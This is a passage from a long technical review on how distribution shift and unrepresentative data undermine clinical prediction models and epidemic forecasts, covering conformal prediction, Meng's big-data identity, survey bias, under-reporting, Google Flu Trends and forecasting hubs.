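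| Long visits missed per 100 patients | 4.1 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The inputs still came from the same pool of patients, so this was almost pure concept shift. The detectors described above would have had nothing to detect. Adding the number of people waiting as an input might help, and Delos Reyes and colleagues recommend including this kind of information about the system.

Whether the change appears harmful depends on the performance measure. With 20% more arrivals, the figures imply that overall accuracy rose from about 77% to 81%, because the model predicted a long visit for about 90% of patients and long visits became more common. But its predictions became less useful, since 88% of the patients it flagged had long visits, hardly more than the 87% among all patients.

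The scenarios were also mild for a disaster. The simulated patients had ordinary complaints, whereas an earthquake would bring many more injuries. The researchers changed only one condition at a time, and they had no records from a real incident to compare with the results. A simulation like this can show that a model is fragile, but a good result is weak evidence that the model is safe, because the real change may be one that nobody simulated.

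### Prediction sets

Instead of predicting whether a model will fail, an analyst can attach a range to each prediction that should contain the outcome at a chosen rate. Conformal prediction does this for any model by using its past errors. Suppose a model predicts length of stay, and its errors for nine held-out patients, in days and sorted by size, are

0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0, 3.0, 6.0

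For 80% coverage with n patients, the threshold is the error in position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up. Here that is the eighth-smallest error, 3.0 days, so a prediction of 5 days becomes a range of 2 to 8 days. If a new patient comes from the same distribution, their error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, and so no more than 3.0 days. This guarantee holds even if the model predicts badly, though the ranges will then be wide.

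Under distribution shift, the new patient's error is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift by giving each past error an importance weight. Suppose the last three errors came from patients over 65, and the ratio of these patients to younger ones is twice as high in the target as in the source. Each of those errors gets a weight of 2, and the others get 1. If the new patient is also over 65, their unknown error also gets a weight of 2, which brings the total weight to 14. The threshold is the smallest error at which the running total reaches 80% of 14, or 11.2. The running total is 10 at an error of 3.0 days and 12 at 6.0 days, so the threshold rises to 6.0 days.

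If the older patients' weights were 10 instead of 2, the nine known errors would have only 78% of the total weight. No finite range could then guarantee 80% coverage, a sign that the source has too few older patients. But the guarantee holds only on average over the target population, so coverage may be lower for some groups. It also requires correct weights and an unchanged relation between inputs and outcome. If a new discharge policy doubled everyone's stay, the ranges would be too narrow and the inputs would not show it.

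In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive version that drops both requirements but needs outcomes. After each outcome, it updates the miss rate used to set the next range:

new rate = old rate + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 20% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the rate from 20% to 16%. The threshold then moves from the eighth error to the ninth, so the next range extends 6.0 days on either side of the prediction instead of 3.0. Each hit raises the rate by one percentage point, so four hits cancel one miss.

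Gibbs and Candès's method guarantees that, over 1,000 outcomes, the share falling outside the predicted ranges will be within 1.7 points of the 20% target, however the data change. In their tests on stock market volatility and county results from the 2020 US election, coverage also stayed close to its target. But the guarantee applies only to the long-run average, so many misses can still occur together at the start of a crisis. The ranges adjust only after outcomes arrive, so a month's delay in outcomes delays the adjustment by a month.

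### Alarms, automatic adaptation and new outcomes

Nguyen and colleagues argue in *When to Trust a PFN* that a detector should come before any method that adapts a model to shift. Their main evidence is that Drift-Resilient TabPFN, which was trained on simulated change, did not fix the failures in their tests and made some worse. That is a good reason not to adapt a model automatically, but it does not show that the detector is dependable. Warning of a failure is easier than fixing it, yet CALD still raised many false alarms and cannot detect pure concept shift.

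Others hold that only outcomes can show whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing first for label shift and then, if there is none, for a change in inputs and outcomes together. Where outcomes are scarce, it suggests substitutes, such as labels from rules or from another model. A substitute helps only if it contains new information about the patient, as an early laboratory result does. A label that another model computes from the same inputs would show no more about the relation than the inputs do.

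New outcomes can also mislead if they are known only for patients whose clinician ordered the relevant test, as in the intensive care data that Ulichney and Coston studied. To avoid this, a hospital would need outcomes for randomly chosen patients, which may mean testing some who would not otherwise be tested.

Detecting a fall in a model's accuracy might not require many known outcomes. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, a random sample of about 100 outcomes gives a 90% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a fall to 86% takes about 550. For a model that reads scans, experts could label 100 new images within days, so a warning method that doesn't need outcomes saves little time. Such a method is more useful for a model that predicts death within five years, but even there, the absence of a warning should not count as evidence that the model still works.

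How useful input-change alarms are depends mainly on how often the relation between inputs and outcomes changes harmfully without a visible change in the inputs. When a model moves to a new place, the inputs usually change too, so a detector may raise an alarm even if the change it detects is not the one causing harm. A new treatment at the same hospital might change the relation but leave the inputs almost unchanged, so the detector could miss it.

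Researchers could settle the question by running several detectors silently at many hospitals for a few years, with all settings and a definition of harm fixed in advance. Each month they would obtain outcomes for a random sample of patients, whether or not an alarm had sounded. If alarms preceded most harmful declines in model performance and were rare otherwise, hospitals could rely on them for early warning. If many declines came without an alarm, hospitals would have to keep collecting outcomes routinely. To find out which response to an alarm led to better predictions, the researchers could also randomize the response to each one, with some hospitals adapting the model automatically and others checking 100 outcomes first.

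## Can a very large sample make up for being unrepresentative?

Collecting outcomes from randomly chosen people is slow and expensive, whereas hospitals, health agencies and websites routinely gather millions of other records, such as the web searches Google once used to track flu. More data reduce random error, but Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that a large sample with even a slight bias often provides very little information about the population.

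### Meng's identity

Let f be the share of a population that enters a dataset and σ the standard deviation of the outcome in the whole population. Let ρ be the correlation, also across the whole population, between entering the data (1 or 0) and the outcome. Then

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error of the sample average equals the covariance between entry into the data and the outcome, divided by f, the fraction of the population in the data. That covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, where ρ is the correlation between entry and outcome and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. This identity is exact however people entered the data, as long as the recorded outcomes are correct.

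For example, suppose 250,000 of 250 million adults answer a yes-or-no question on which the population is evenly split, and ρ is 0.005. Then f is 0.001, σ is 0.5, and the error is

0.005 × √999 × 0.5 = 0.079

The survey would report 57.9% "yes" instead of 50%, with a conventional margin of error of only 0.2 points. A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, which is 7.9 points when n is 40. The 250,000 responses therefore have an effective sample size of about 40.

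A correlation of 0.005 is not negligible when so few people respond, because ρ cannot exceed about 0.03. Here it means that 1.16 in every thousand "yes" people responded, compared with 0.84 in every thousand "no" people, so "yes" people were 38% more likely to respond. In a random sample from this population, ρ would typically be about 0.00006.

Whether more responses would help depends on what stays the same. If ρ stayed at 0.005 and half of all adults responded, the error would fall to a quarter of a point. But if "yes" people remained 38% more likely to respond, the error would not change at all. If every "yes" person and 73% of the "no" people responded, the data would cover 86% of adults and still show 57.9% "yes". Sample size guarantees a small error only when coverage is nearly complete. A blog post titled *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) gives the example of a 99% sample, which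 has almost no error even if it is somewhat biased. In the evenly split population, leaving out 1% of people could shift the result by at most half a point.

Meng applied the identity to the 2016 US presidential election. Data from a large survey implied a correlation ρ of about −0.005 for Trump voters. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. But this calculation was possible only after the election. Everyone in a sample has responded, so the sample alone contains no direct information about ρ.

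The identity is about averages, but it also matters for prediction, because a flexible model predicts roughly the average outcome among similar people in the data. In the town of 10,000 people, sample A had too many older people, but ρ was zero within each age group, so a larger sample of that kind would have given better predictions. Sample B had too many ill people. Among people under 50, ρ was 0.14, so its 530 records from that group estimated the group's risk only about as accurately as six random ones would have.

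### Surveys of vaccination

Researchers had a rare chance to check large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, because governments counted the doses. In 2021 Valerie Bradley and colleagues compared three US surveys with official figures. The table shows the surveys' overestimates of vaccine uptake up to May 2021, as *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding in Internet-Based Epidemiology* reports them. The last column shows the size of a random sample that would have the same typical error if true uptake was about 60%.

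| | Responses | Overestimate | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points | 8 |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points | 12 |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a week | 5 points | 96 |

The organizers of all three surveys had already weighted the responses to match the population on traits such as age. The weighting did not correct for whatever else made vaccinated people more likely to respond. The models that overestimated mental health problems were trained on one of these surveys, the Household Pulse.

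The pattern was similar in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys with government records from May to September 2021. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, overestimated vaccine uptake by an average of 37 points even after weighting. The smaller one, with 2,700, overestimated it by 14. The larger surveys did worse because they recruited people differently, not because of their size, though their size made the wrong estimates look precise.

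Past survey errors do not reliably predict future ones. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 German surveys of vaccination among people aged 18 to 59 and found errors ranging from −10.7 to +17.8 points. Seven of the eight surveys from the first half of 2021 underestimated uptake, while most later ones overestimated it. Correcting the later surveys using the earlier errors would usually have made them worse.

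### How testing creates false associations

Most epidemic models learn from case reports, which are also large and unrepresentative. A person becomes a reported case only after getting a test, and many things affect who gets one. Gareth Griffith and colleagues warned in 2020 that this can lead to collider bias, in which two things that both make a test more likely become related among the people tested, even if they are unrelated in the population.

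In the invented example below, 5% of health workers and 5% of everyone else are infected. Hospitals test 80% of health workers, whether or not they are ill. Other people get tested mainly when they have symptoms, so 60% of those infected and 4% of those uninfected are tested.

| | Health workers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Infected | 50 | 450 |
| Tested | 800 | 612 |
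| Positive tests | 40 | 270 |
| Share of tests that are positive | 5% | 44% |
| Reported cases per 100 people | 4 | 3 |

A model trained on the test results would learn that working in healthcare protects people from infection, while one trained on reported cases per person would learn that it raises their risk. Both conclusions would be wrong, and ten times as much data of the same kind would not change them.

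Testing the sickest people first also distorts death rates. Suhail and Afzal (2021), in *Incorporating and addressing testing bias within estimates of epidemic dynamics for SARS-CoV-2*, simulated an epidemic in which 15% of infected people had severe symptoms and 2% of those died, a true death rate of 0.3%. If only people with severe symptoms got tested, the death rate among known cases would eventually be 2%. But early in an epidemic, deaths divided by cases can be too low, because many recent cases have not yet ended in death or recovery. The estimate can therefore go from too low to too high even if the testing policy stays the same.

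### How missed infections distort a fitted model

Under-ascertainment, the failure of surveillance to record some infections, can ruin a model's estimates without spoiling its fit to the data. Pant, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving parameter uncertainty in SIR models through population-level serological surveillance*, showed this with the SIR model. It divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered:

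new infections per day = β × S × I / N

recoveries per day = γ × I

Researchers simulated an epidemic among a million people with a daily transmission rate (β) of 0.2 and a daily recovery rate (γ) of 0.1, so an infected person recovered after ten days on average and at first infected two others (β/γ). When they kept only one infection in 50 and fitted the model as if the data were complete, the curve matched the data to within 2%. But the estimate of γ was about 1,000% too high, the estimate of β was about 500% too high, and the estimate of β/γ was off by about 50%.

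The detected epidemic is too small for the model to fit with the correct rates. At its peak, only about 0.3% of the population seems to be infected, instead of 15%. The model can produce such a low peak only if each infected person infects barely more than one other. To match the speed of growth as well, it needs infection and recovery rates that are both far too high, as if people recovered in about a day.

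Adding the detection rate to the model as an unknown does not solve the problem. Suppose β is 0.2, surveillance detects 10% of infections, and almost everyone is susceptible at the start. The case reports would be exactly the same if β were 0.4, surveillance detected 20% of infections, half the population were already immune, and half as many people were infected at the start. The second epidemic has half as many infections as the first, but no number of case reports would be enough to distinguish the two.

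Case reports can still show whether an epidemic is growing, as long as the detection rate stays constant, because the effective reproduction number (the average number of people whom each infected person currently infects) is the same in both versions. If officials double the share of infections they detect while true infections stay level, reported cases will double. Pant and colleagues assume a constant rate and list changes in testing as a problem for future work.

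### Matching the reports but not the infections

A forecasting model can score well by predicting which infections will go unreported. *Leveraging Simulation Data to Understand Bias in Predictive Models of Infectious Disease* (Züfle, Salim and colleagues, 2024) describes a city with four neighborhoods where test kits are expensive, so people in poorer areas report few of their infections. For example, suppose each neighborhood has 100 infections, and people report 80 of them in the rich neighborhood and 20 in each of the other three.

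| | Rich neighborhood | Each poorer neighborhood | Total error against reports | Total error against infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | 100 | 100 | | |
| Reported cases | 80 | 20 | | |
| Model trained on reports | 80 | 20 | 0 | 260 |
| Model of equal spread | 100 | 100 | 260 | 0 |

Anyone comparing the models on reported cases would choose the one that misses 260 of the 400 infections. Züfle and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about machine learning models, not a finding. The model of equal spread also has an advantage in their example, because experts chose its transmission and recovery rates. The SIR experiment showed that a model with realistic equations can be badly wrong if its rates come from the case reports.

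Researchers cannot tell from real data how often this happens, because nobody knows the true number of infections in each neighborhood. *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation to Control Data Bias* (Kong, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents a simulator in which they can see every infection. In its demonstration, 5,000 simulated people in downtown Atlanta go home, work, eat at restaurants and meet friends over 30 days. They can infect others in the same place, and age, income, race and sex do not directly affect anyone's chance of infection.

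The researchers then decided who reported an infection. In one version, people over 50 reported 80% of infections and everyone else reported 20%. Other versions used rates of 70% and 30% or 60% and 40%, or divided people by income, race or sex. The resulting map of reported cases resembled the census map of whichever group reported more, although the true infections were spread fairly evenly. Kong and colleagues did not test any forecasting models on these data.

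The reporting rates in the simulator are round numbers, not measurements. *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making* (Khaokaew, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses language models to decide who reports symptoms. The researchers asked four models at least five times about each of 96 combinations of age, race, sex, education and income. Income and education affected the answers most. Using language models makes the simulated behavior more varied, but not necessarily more accurate, since they gave badly wrong rates of depression when Keough used them to simulate a population.

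### Three forecasting models on biased data

Lupin Cai (2025) compared three forecasting models on data like these in an undergraduate honors thesis, *Amplification of Demographic Bias in Epidemiological Forecasting*. ARIMA predicts each area's cases from its own recent past, Cola-GNN is a neural network that also uses cases in connected areas, and SIR-NN is a neural network built around the SIR equations.

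The first two models, ARIMA and Cola-GNN, forecast cases in 27 areas from 30 days of simulated data. ARIMA's average error was 3.3 cases in areas with more older people and 2.4 in the others, while Cola-GNN's was 6.0 in the former and 4.9 in the latter. Cai interprets such differences as evidence that the models amplify bias in the data. However, the thesis is inconsistent about whether older or younger people reported fewer infections, so it is unclear which areas should have had the larger errors. Two tables also give Cola-GNN's relative errors for the two groups of areas in opposite order.

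All three models then forecast COVID-19 cases in Georgia's 159 counties. Cai treated the reported cases as the truth and removed some of them to imitate underreporting among people aged 65 and over. The table gives average errors in daily cases, measured against the original reports.

| | Counties with fewer older people | Counties with more older people |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Cola-GNN | 8.7 | 8.4 |
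| SIR-NN | 29.8 | 29.1 |
| Average number of cases removed | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Average daily cases | 20.6 | 3.6 |

The bias was tiny compared with the forecasting errors, so it can hardly explain the differences between the two groups of counties. The models were also too inaccurate for a fair test. If the average daily counts in the table also hold for the test period, a forecast of zero cases every day would have been more accurate than all three models in the counties with more older people, and more accurate than SIR-NN in the other counties too.

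Every model's forecasts were slightly closer to the biased counts than to the originals, by 0.3 to 0.4 cases. But a forecast of zero, which has learned nothing from the data, would also be closer to the biased counts. A better experiment would use the simulator's 80% and 20% reporting rates, train each model on both the reported and the complete data, and repeat the comparison over many simulated epidemics. The difference between the two versions of each model would measure the harm done by the bias.

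### Random testing and blood surveys

The most direct remedy is to test randomly chosen people, whether or not they have symptoms. Suhail and Afzal propose testing a representative group every week to follow an epidemic from its start. This works poorly while infections are rare, since 1,000 tests would find only about five infections if 0.5% of the population were infected. It also requires most of the chosen people to agree to be tested. If infected people refuse more often than others, ρ is no longer close to zero and Meng's identity applies again.

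Estimating death rates requires larger samples. Suhail and Afzal calculate that where half the population has been infected, testing 1,000 people may be enough to show that the death rate is much lower than 1%. This is optimistic, because a single death among the 500 infected people in the sample would put the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at 1.1%. With no deaths, the upper limit would be 0.7%, but if the true death rate is 0.3%, the chance of no deaths is only about 22%.

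Blood surveys test for antibodies, which reveal past as well as current infections, so they could distinguish the two epidemics that produced identical case reports. Early on, a survey would find antibodies in almost nobody in the first epidemic but in half the population in the second. Pant and colleagues found that adding one blood survey to the case reports greatly narrowed the plausible ranges of β and the detection rate, even with 40% random noise in the case reports and 10% in the survey. However, surveys that underestimated past infection by 10% to 30% led to wrong estimates. All the data were also simulated and covered the whole epidemic, so the benefit during a real outbreak may be smaller.

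The estimated cost of testing a random sample from a population of a million is about $69,000, or 1,000 antibody tests at $69 each, provided that more than 2% of people have been infected. This estimate excludes the cost of recruiting the sample and assumes a very accurate test. If 2% of people have been infected and the test detects 90% of them but gives false positives for 3% of everyone else, 1,000 tests will produce about 18 true positives and 29 false ones. The analyst can subtract the expected false positives, but a small error in the 3% figure would then greatly affect the result. Antibodies also fade, so a late survey can miss early infections.

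### Correcting contact surveys

Epidemic models often use surveys of who meets whom. Even a perfectly random sample can mislead in these surveys, because participants must guess the age or race of people they hardly know, and they tend to underestimate the ages of older people. In *Simulating the impact of perception bias on social contact surveys*, Harris, Alexander and colleagues (2025) simulated surveys, each with 10,000 randomly chosen participants, in a model of New Mexico with 2.1 million people. They based the size of the errors on published experiments.

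Mistakes about age lowered the typical participant's reported daily contacts with people aged 65 and over by 0.1 to 0.4. An epidemic model that used these answers missed about 22,000 infections in that age group. In a separate test, mistakes about race made the model miss about 30,000 infections among people who were not White. Surveying more people would not help, because the error is in the answers rather than in how participants were chosen.

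An analyst could correct for misjudged ages if a study had compared participants' guesses with their contacts' true ages in realistic conditions. Harris and colleagues call for such studies but do not test a correction. Existing surveys allow a partial check, since the total number of contacts between older and younger people should be the same whichever group reports them. After adjustment for population size, older participants reported a higher rate of these contacts than younger participants in seven of eight countries in a well-known European survey. Misjudged ages could explain this, but so could other differences in how the two groups answered.

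### Locating missed infections with phone data

*Inferring Locations and Correcting Bias in Infectious Disease Data Using Human Mobility* (Tucker, Stone and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating where unreported infections occurred. The method uses the genetic sequences of viruses from known cases to estimate who infected whom and how many infections are missing from each chain of transmission. It then uses mobile phone data on travel between areas to estimate where the people missing from those chains were.

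They used cross-entropy, where lower is better, to measure how well the method's map of cases matched the true one. In 40 simulated outbreaks, each with 50 sequenced cases, the method reduced cross-entropy by an average of 39.4% compared with the map of known cases. It also beat a map that assigned cases in proportion to population. The researchers meant richer people to report more often in these simulations, but their published formula gives everyone almost the same reporting rate, about 10%. If they used the formula as printed, the simulations had many missing cases but almost no income bias.

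The test on real data used coronavirus sequences from Georgia, 41% of which came from a county with 1.4% of the state's population. Tucker and colleagues report an average reduction of 16.1% across six virus lineages and write that all six improved. Their table shows that one, BA.2, got slightly worse, and that including it lowers the average from 16.1% to 13%. The population map, which needs no genetic or phone data, was more accurate for five of the six lineages.

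The researchers argue that their method suits the start of an outbreak, before cases have spread in proportion to population, whereas the real lineages lasted 113 to 260 days. That is plausible, but they have shown it only in simulations. The test on real data also treated reported cases as the truth, so it could not show whether the method finds unreported infections. The method needs sequences labeled with the patient's location instead of the laboratory's, and phone data that cover all groups well. Both are often lacking, especially early in an outbreak.

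### Using a small random sample with a large biased one

A large biased dataset can still be useful alongside a small random one if the analyst does not weight it by its size. Suppose a random survey of 1,000 people accompanies the 250,000 responses in the first example. Pooling all the answers would give the random survey 0.4% of the weight and leave the error at nearly eight points. Weighting the two surveys by effective sample size, 1,000 and 40, would give the random survey 96% of the weight. The analyst would have to guess the 40 from similar surveys, but even a rough guess would be better than weighting by the number of responses.

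For prediction, the large dataset may contribute more. A model trained on millions of records like sample B would need only a lower intercept, which could be estimated from the outcomes of 500 random residents. The corrected risk for people over 50 would probably be between 7% and 14%, compared with a true value of 10% and an uncorrected prediction of 30.8%. The random sample alone would give a similar range for two age groups, but it would be too small to train a model with dozens of inputs.

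A single correction is enough here only because selection in sample B changed everyone's odds by the same factor. If the factor had differed between groups, the analyst would have needed enough randomly sampled outcomes from each group to correct each one separately.

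## Do epidemic forecasts hold up as conditions change?

Conditions in an epidemic usually change before a random survey can be used to correct the reports. People stay at home when they hear cases are rising, governments close and reopen schools, laboratories run short of tests, and the pathogen evolves. Each of these can change how this month's reports relate to next month's cases, so forecasters face concept shift much of the time. A forecast can itself cause concept shift if it persuades people to take precautions.

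Forecasters also start from counts that will later be revised. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) note in *SPATIALEPIBENCH* that US officials assign deaths to the date they occurred, so recent counts keep rising as more death certificates arrive. Suppose an area has 1,000 cases in each of three weeks, but the health agency has received all the reports for the first week, 95% for the second and 80% for the third. The forecaster sees 1,000, 950 and 800, and a model that extends trends will predict a further fall even though the true number of cases is steady. A model trained only on the final version of old data would have had no examples of this pattern.

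### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008, was an attempt to avoid waiting for reports. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but one to two weeks late. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues at Google and CDC explained in *Nature* in 2009 how web searches could fill the gap. They took the 50 million most common US search queries and tested how closely the weekly frequency of each one had followed CDC's figures in nine regions. They kept the best 45 and fitted the line

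logit(share of doctor visits for flu-like illness) = a + b × logit(share of searches that use the chosen queries)

On held-out data from 2007–08, Google Flu Trends' estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. But those data came from another ordinary winter. With 50 million candidate search queries and only 1,152 data points to match, some queries were bound to fit just because they were seasonal, even if they had nothing to do with flu. Searches about high school basketball were among the 100 best matches because the basketball season coincides with the flu season.

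In spring 2009 a new flu strain, H1N1, spread outside the usual season, and Google Flu Trends largely missed the first wave. Google then changed the set of search queries the model used. In the winter of 2012–13 the new model overestimated flu, at one point putting the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness at more than twice the CDC's figure.

David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that Google Flu Trends' estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They blamed overfitting and changes to Google's search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Such changes could increase flu searches even if flu cases did not rise. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders could not test it properly because Google had not published the queries the model used.

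Lazer and colleagues showed that Google search data still contained useful information. Google's estimates had an average error of 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple model that used only CDC's older reports. Combining Google's estimates with those reports reduced the error to 0.23. Much of the error in Google's estimates arose because the model was not updated as people's searches changed, although it could have been corrected every week using CDC's reports.

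ARGO, which Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and Samuel Kou published in 2015, makes that correction. Each week it refits a regression to the previous two years of data, using CDC's reports for the past 52 weeks and the frequencies of about 100 search queries. A penalty removes queries that add little. ARGO was more accurate than the last version of Google Flu Trends and than a model using CDC's reports alone, which supports the view that users should keep updating a model. But it estimates current flu activity rather than future activity, and it depends on CDC continuing to publish reports. It can also be slow to adjust when searches change, because four weeks later only four of the 104 weeks in its data reflect the change.

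### Live forecasts of COVID-19 and flu

The best evidence about forecasting under changing conditions comes from hubs, where teams submit forecasts every week before anyone knows the outcome. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began in April 2020 and eventually collected forecasts from 110 models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) summarizes its results for deaths up to November 2021 and compares 28 models with a naive baseline that repeats the last observed value. The median model's error was 13% lower than the baseline's, and the best model's was 33% lower.

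Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, which follow cases by several weeks. Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026) report in *Leveraging Synthetic and Genetic Data to Improve Epidemic Forecasting* that only 7 of 22 models beat the naive baseline on cases.

The forecasts were worst when conditions changed fastest. In a 2024 evaluation of COVID-19 case forecasts, Velma Lopez and colleagues found that 95% prediction intervals covered fewer than half of the outcomes while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. An annual average can hide such a failure, since coverage of 97% in four fifths of the weeks and 50% in the rest would still average 88%.

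Errors also grow as forecasts reach further ahead. In the Hub's evaluation of death forecasts, Estee Cramer and colleagues found that errors at 20 weeks were three to five times as large as at one week. Forecasters can widen their prediction intervals to allow for this, but often not by enough. Osthus and colleagues tested eight models of their own on past COVID-19 data. The share of outcomes that fell within the models' intervals was close to its target one week ahead but below it by four weeks.

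### Why ensembles did better

The Hub also published an ensemble, which for most of the pandemic took the median of the submitted forecasts at each probability level. Its error for deaths was 34% lower than the baseline's, only one percentage point better than the best single model. The ensemble was still the safer choice, because nobody knew in advance which model would be best, and a median is hardly affected if one model fails badly.

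If N equally good, unbiased models have errors with correlation ρ, the typical error of their average, divided by that of a single model, is

√((1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N)

Dudley and Eisenberg estimate an average correlation of about 0.6 among a set of the Hub's case models. Many of the models used similar methods and the same data, which probably explains the correlation. At that correlation, an ensemble of 28 models would have 0.78 times the error of a typical model, compared with 0.19 times if the models were independent. Tripling the number of models would leave the ratio at 0.78. Multiplying the median model's relative error for deaths, 0.87, by 0.78 gives 0.68, close to the ensemble's actual 0.66. The match is partly luck, since the correlation comes from cases and the errors from deaths, but it suggests why dozens of models helped so little.

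The formula also assumes that the models are unbiased. At the start of a wave, however, most of them predict too few cases, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove this shared error.

FluSight, CDC's project for forecasting flu, had similar results. In 2024, Sarabeth Mathis and colleagues evaluated its forecasts of hospital admissions. Six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The ensemble ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. It also had lower coverage at longer horizons and difficulty when admissions changed rapidly.

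### A forecaster trained only on simulated outbreaks

Most of these models had little history to learn from, especially in 2020. Some researchers therefore pretrain a network on many outbreaks and apply it to a new disease without retraining. Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) trained one such network, Mantis, on more than 400 million days of simulated outbreaks and no real ones. The simulated diseases spread between people, through insects or through the environment, with varying immunity, seasonality and interventions. A second program then adds missed cases, delays and noise to make the data resemble real surveillance. Mantis learns to use these imperfect records to predict what comes next.

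The table compares its average error with that of the best rival in the published results. The naive baseline scores 1, and lower scores are better.

| | Mantis | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths | 0.65 | 0.66 (Hub ensemble) |
| Local flu admissions | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| Visits for flu-like illness | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Dengue | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Smallpox | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Scarlet fever | 0.80 | 0.87 |
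| Hepatitis B | 0.85 | 0.82 |

These are impressive results for a network that was not trained on any real epidemics. Hepatitis B can last for years, whereas the longest average infectious period in the simulations was ten days. But Dudley and colleagues point out that hepatitis B counts mostly fluctuate around a stable level, so forecasting them was not a demanding test of transfer.

A later abstract of *Mantis* describes a comparison with 78 models across 16 diseases. For most diseases the test was easier than that total implies, because only COVID-19 in the table above involved the Hub's expert teams. For each of the other diseases, Mantis was compared with two standard statistical methods and a small neural network, which often did no better than repeating the last value. On COVID-19, Mantis led the ensemble by one point, but the ensemble had the better weighted interval score (0.61 compared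 with 0.63), which also takes the intervals into account.

The COVID-19 comparison also favored Mantis in a way that is hard to measure. The Hub's teams forecast a new disease as it spread, while the developers of Mantis designed their simulator years later, when they knew what a pandemic with repeated waves, lockdowns and changing immunity looked like. They could build that knowledge into the simulator without training Mantis on COVID-19 data.

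Even simulated data can have sampling bias. The simulator, which Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg describe in *Reservoir* (2026), discards runs that produce fewer than five or ten infections, depending on the type of disease. Its default data therefore overrepresent infections that spread easily. This probably has little effect on forecasts that start once an outbreak is visible, but it would matter for predicting whether the first few cases will lead to an outbreak. According to *Reservoir*, public health agencies in several countries now use Mantis, so results from live use should become available.

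### Adding real epidemics to the training data

In *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a network called CAPE first on simulations and then on records of seven real diseases. Their simulator assembles random models from 12 possible groups of people, such as the susceptible, the infectious and the vaccinated. CAPE learns to predict all of these groups, although real surveillance usually records only infections. For each forecast, CAPE runs many times with different groups switched off, and the spread of the results indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

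In tests on historical US records of 17 diseases, the epidemic forecasting model CAPE had an average squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.235 for the older statistical method ARIMA. In the main comparison, it beat the best rival method on 11 of the 17 diseases.

Most of the difference between the averages comes from influenza, on which ARIMA had an exceptionally large error of 1.725. Without influenza, the averages are 0.137 for CAPE and 0.142 for ARIMA. CAPE still did better on most diseases, but its typical advantage over ARIMA, a method from the 1970s, was small. Several simpler models did better than CAPE on influenza.

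The real epidemics contributed less than the simulations. A version of CAPE trained only on simulations had an average error of 0.161, so adding the seven real diseases reduced the error by about 4%. In a separate experiment with the amount of data held constant, pretraining on diseases unlike the target gave a slightly lower error than pretraining on similar ones (0.324 compared with 0.338), and using all of them gave the lowest (0.309). This supports the fourth view, that varied data are preferable, although the differences are modest.

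Osthus and colleagues tried to imitate the start of a pandemic more directly. They trained networks on about 2,200 records of other respiratory diseases from before 2020, on about 73,000 simulated series, or on both. They then forecast weekly COVID-19 cases in US states without any training on COVID-19 data. All eight versions had errors 7% to 22% lower than the naive baseline. Training on simulations worked better than training on real records, and using both worked best.

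Half of the versions also used genetic data to forecast each variant of the virus separately, then added up the results. The invented example below shows why this can help. The old variant falls by 20% a week while a new one doubles.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old variant | 1,000 | 800 | 640 | 512 | 410 |
| New variant | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| All cases | 1,050 | 900 | 840 | 912 | 1,210 |

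In week 3 the total is still falling, which gives a model no basis for predicting the rise unless it also has data on both variants. The most accurate version, trained on all the data, used variant data. In New Mexico, the versions with variant data also correctly forecast a steep fall after the Omicron peak, while the others forecast a flat line or a mild decline.

However, Osthus and colleagues used case counts and genetic data as they stood in September 2023, after all the delays and revisions. In week 3 of a real epidemic, laboratories might have sequenced few or no samples of the new variant. Several of the networks had lower errors than the Hub's ensemble, but the ensemble used the incomplete data available at the time, so this does not show that the networks would have been more accurate in real time.

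### Benchmarks that disagree about the simplest forecast

Three benchmarks from 2026 compare forecasting methods on much more data. Their results differ on whether the methods beat a forecast that repeats the last observed value.

| | SpatialEpiBench | EpiCastBench | IDOBE |
|---|---|---|---|
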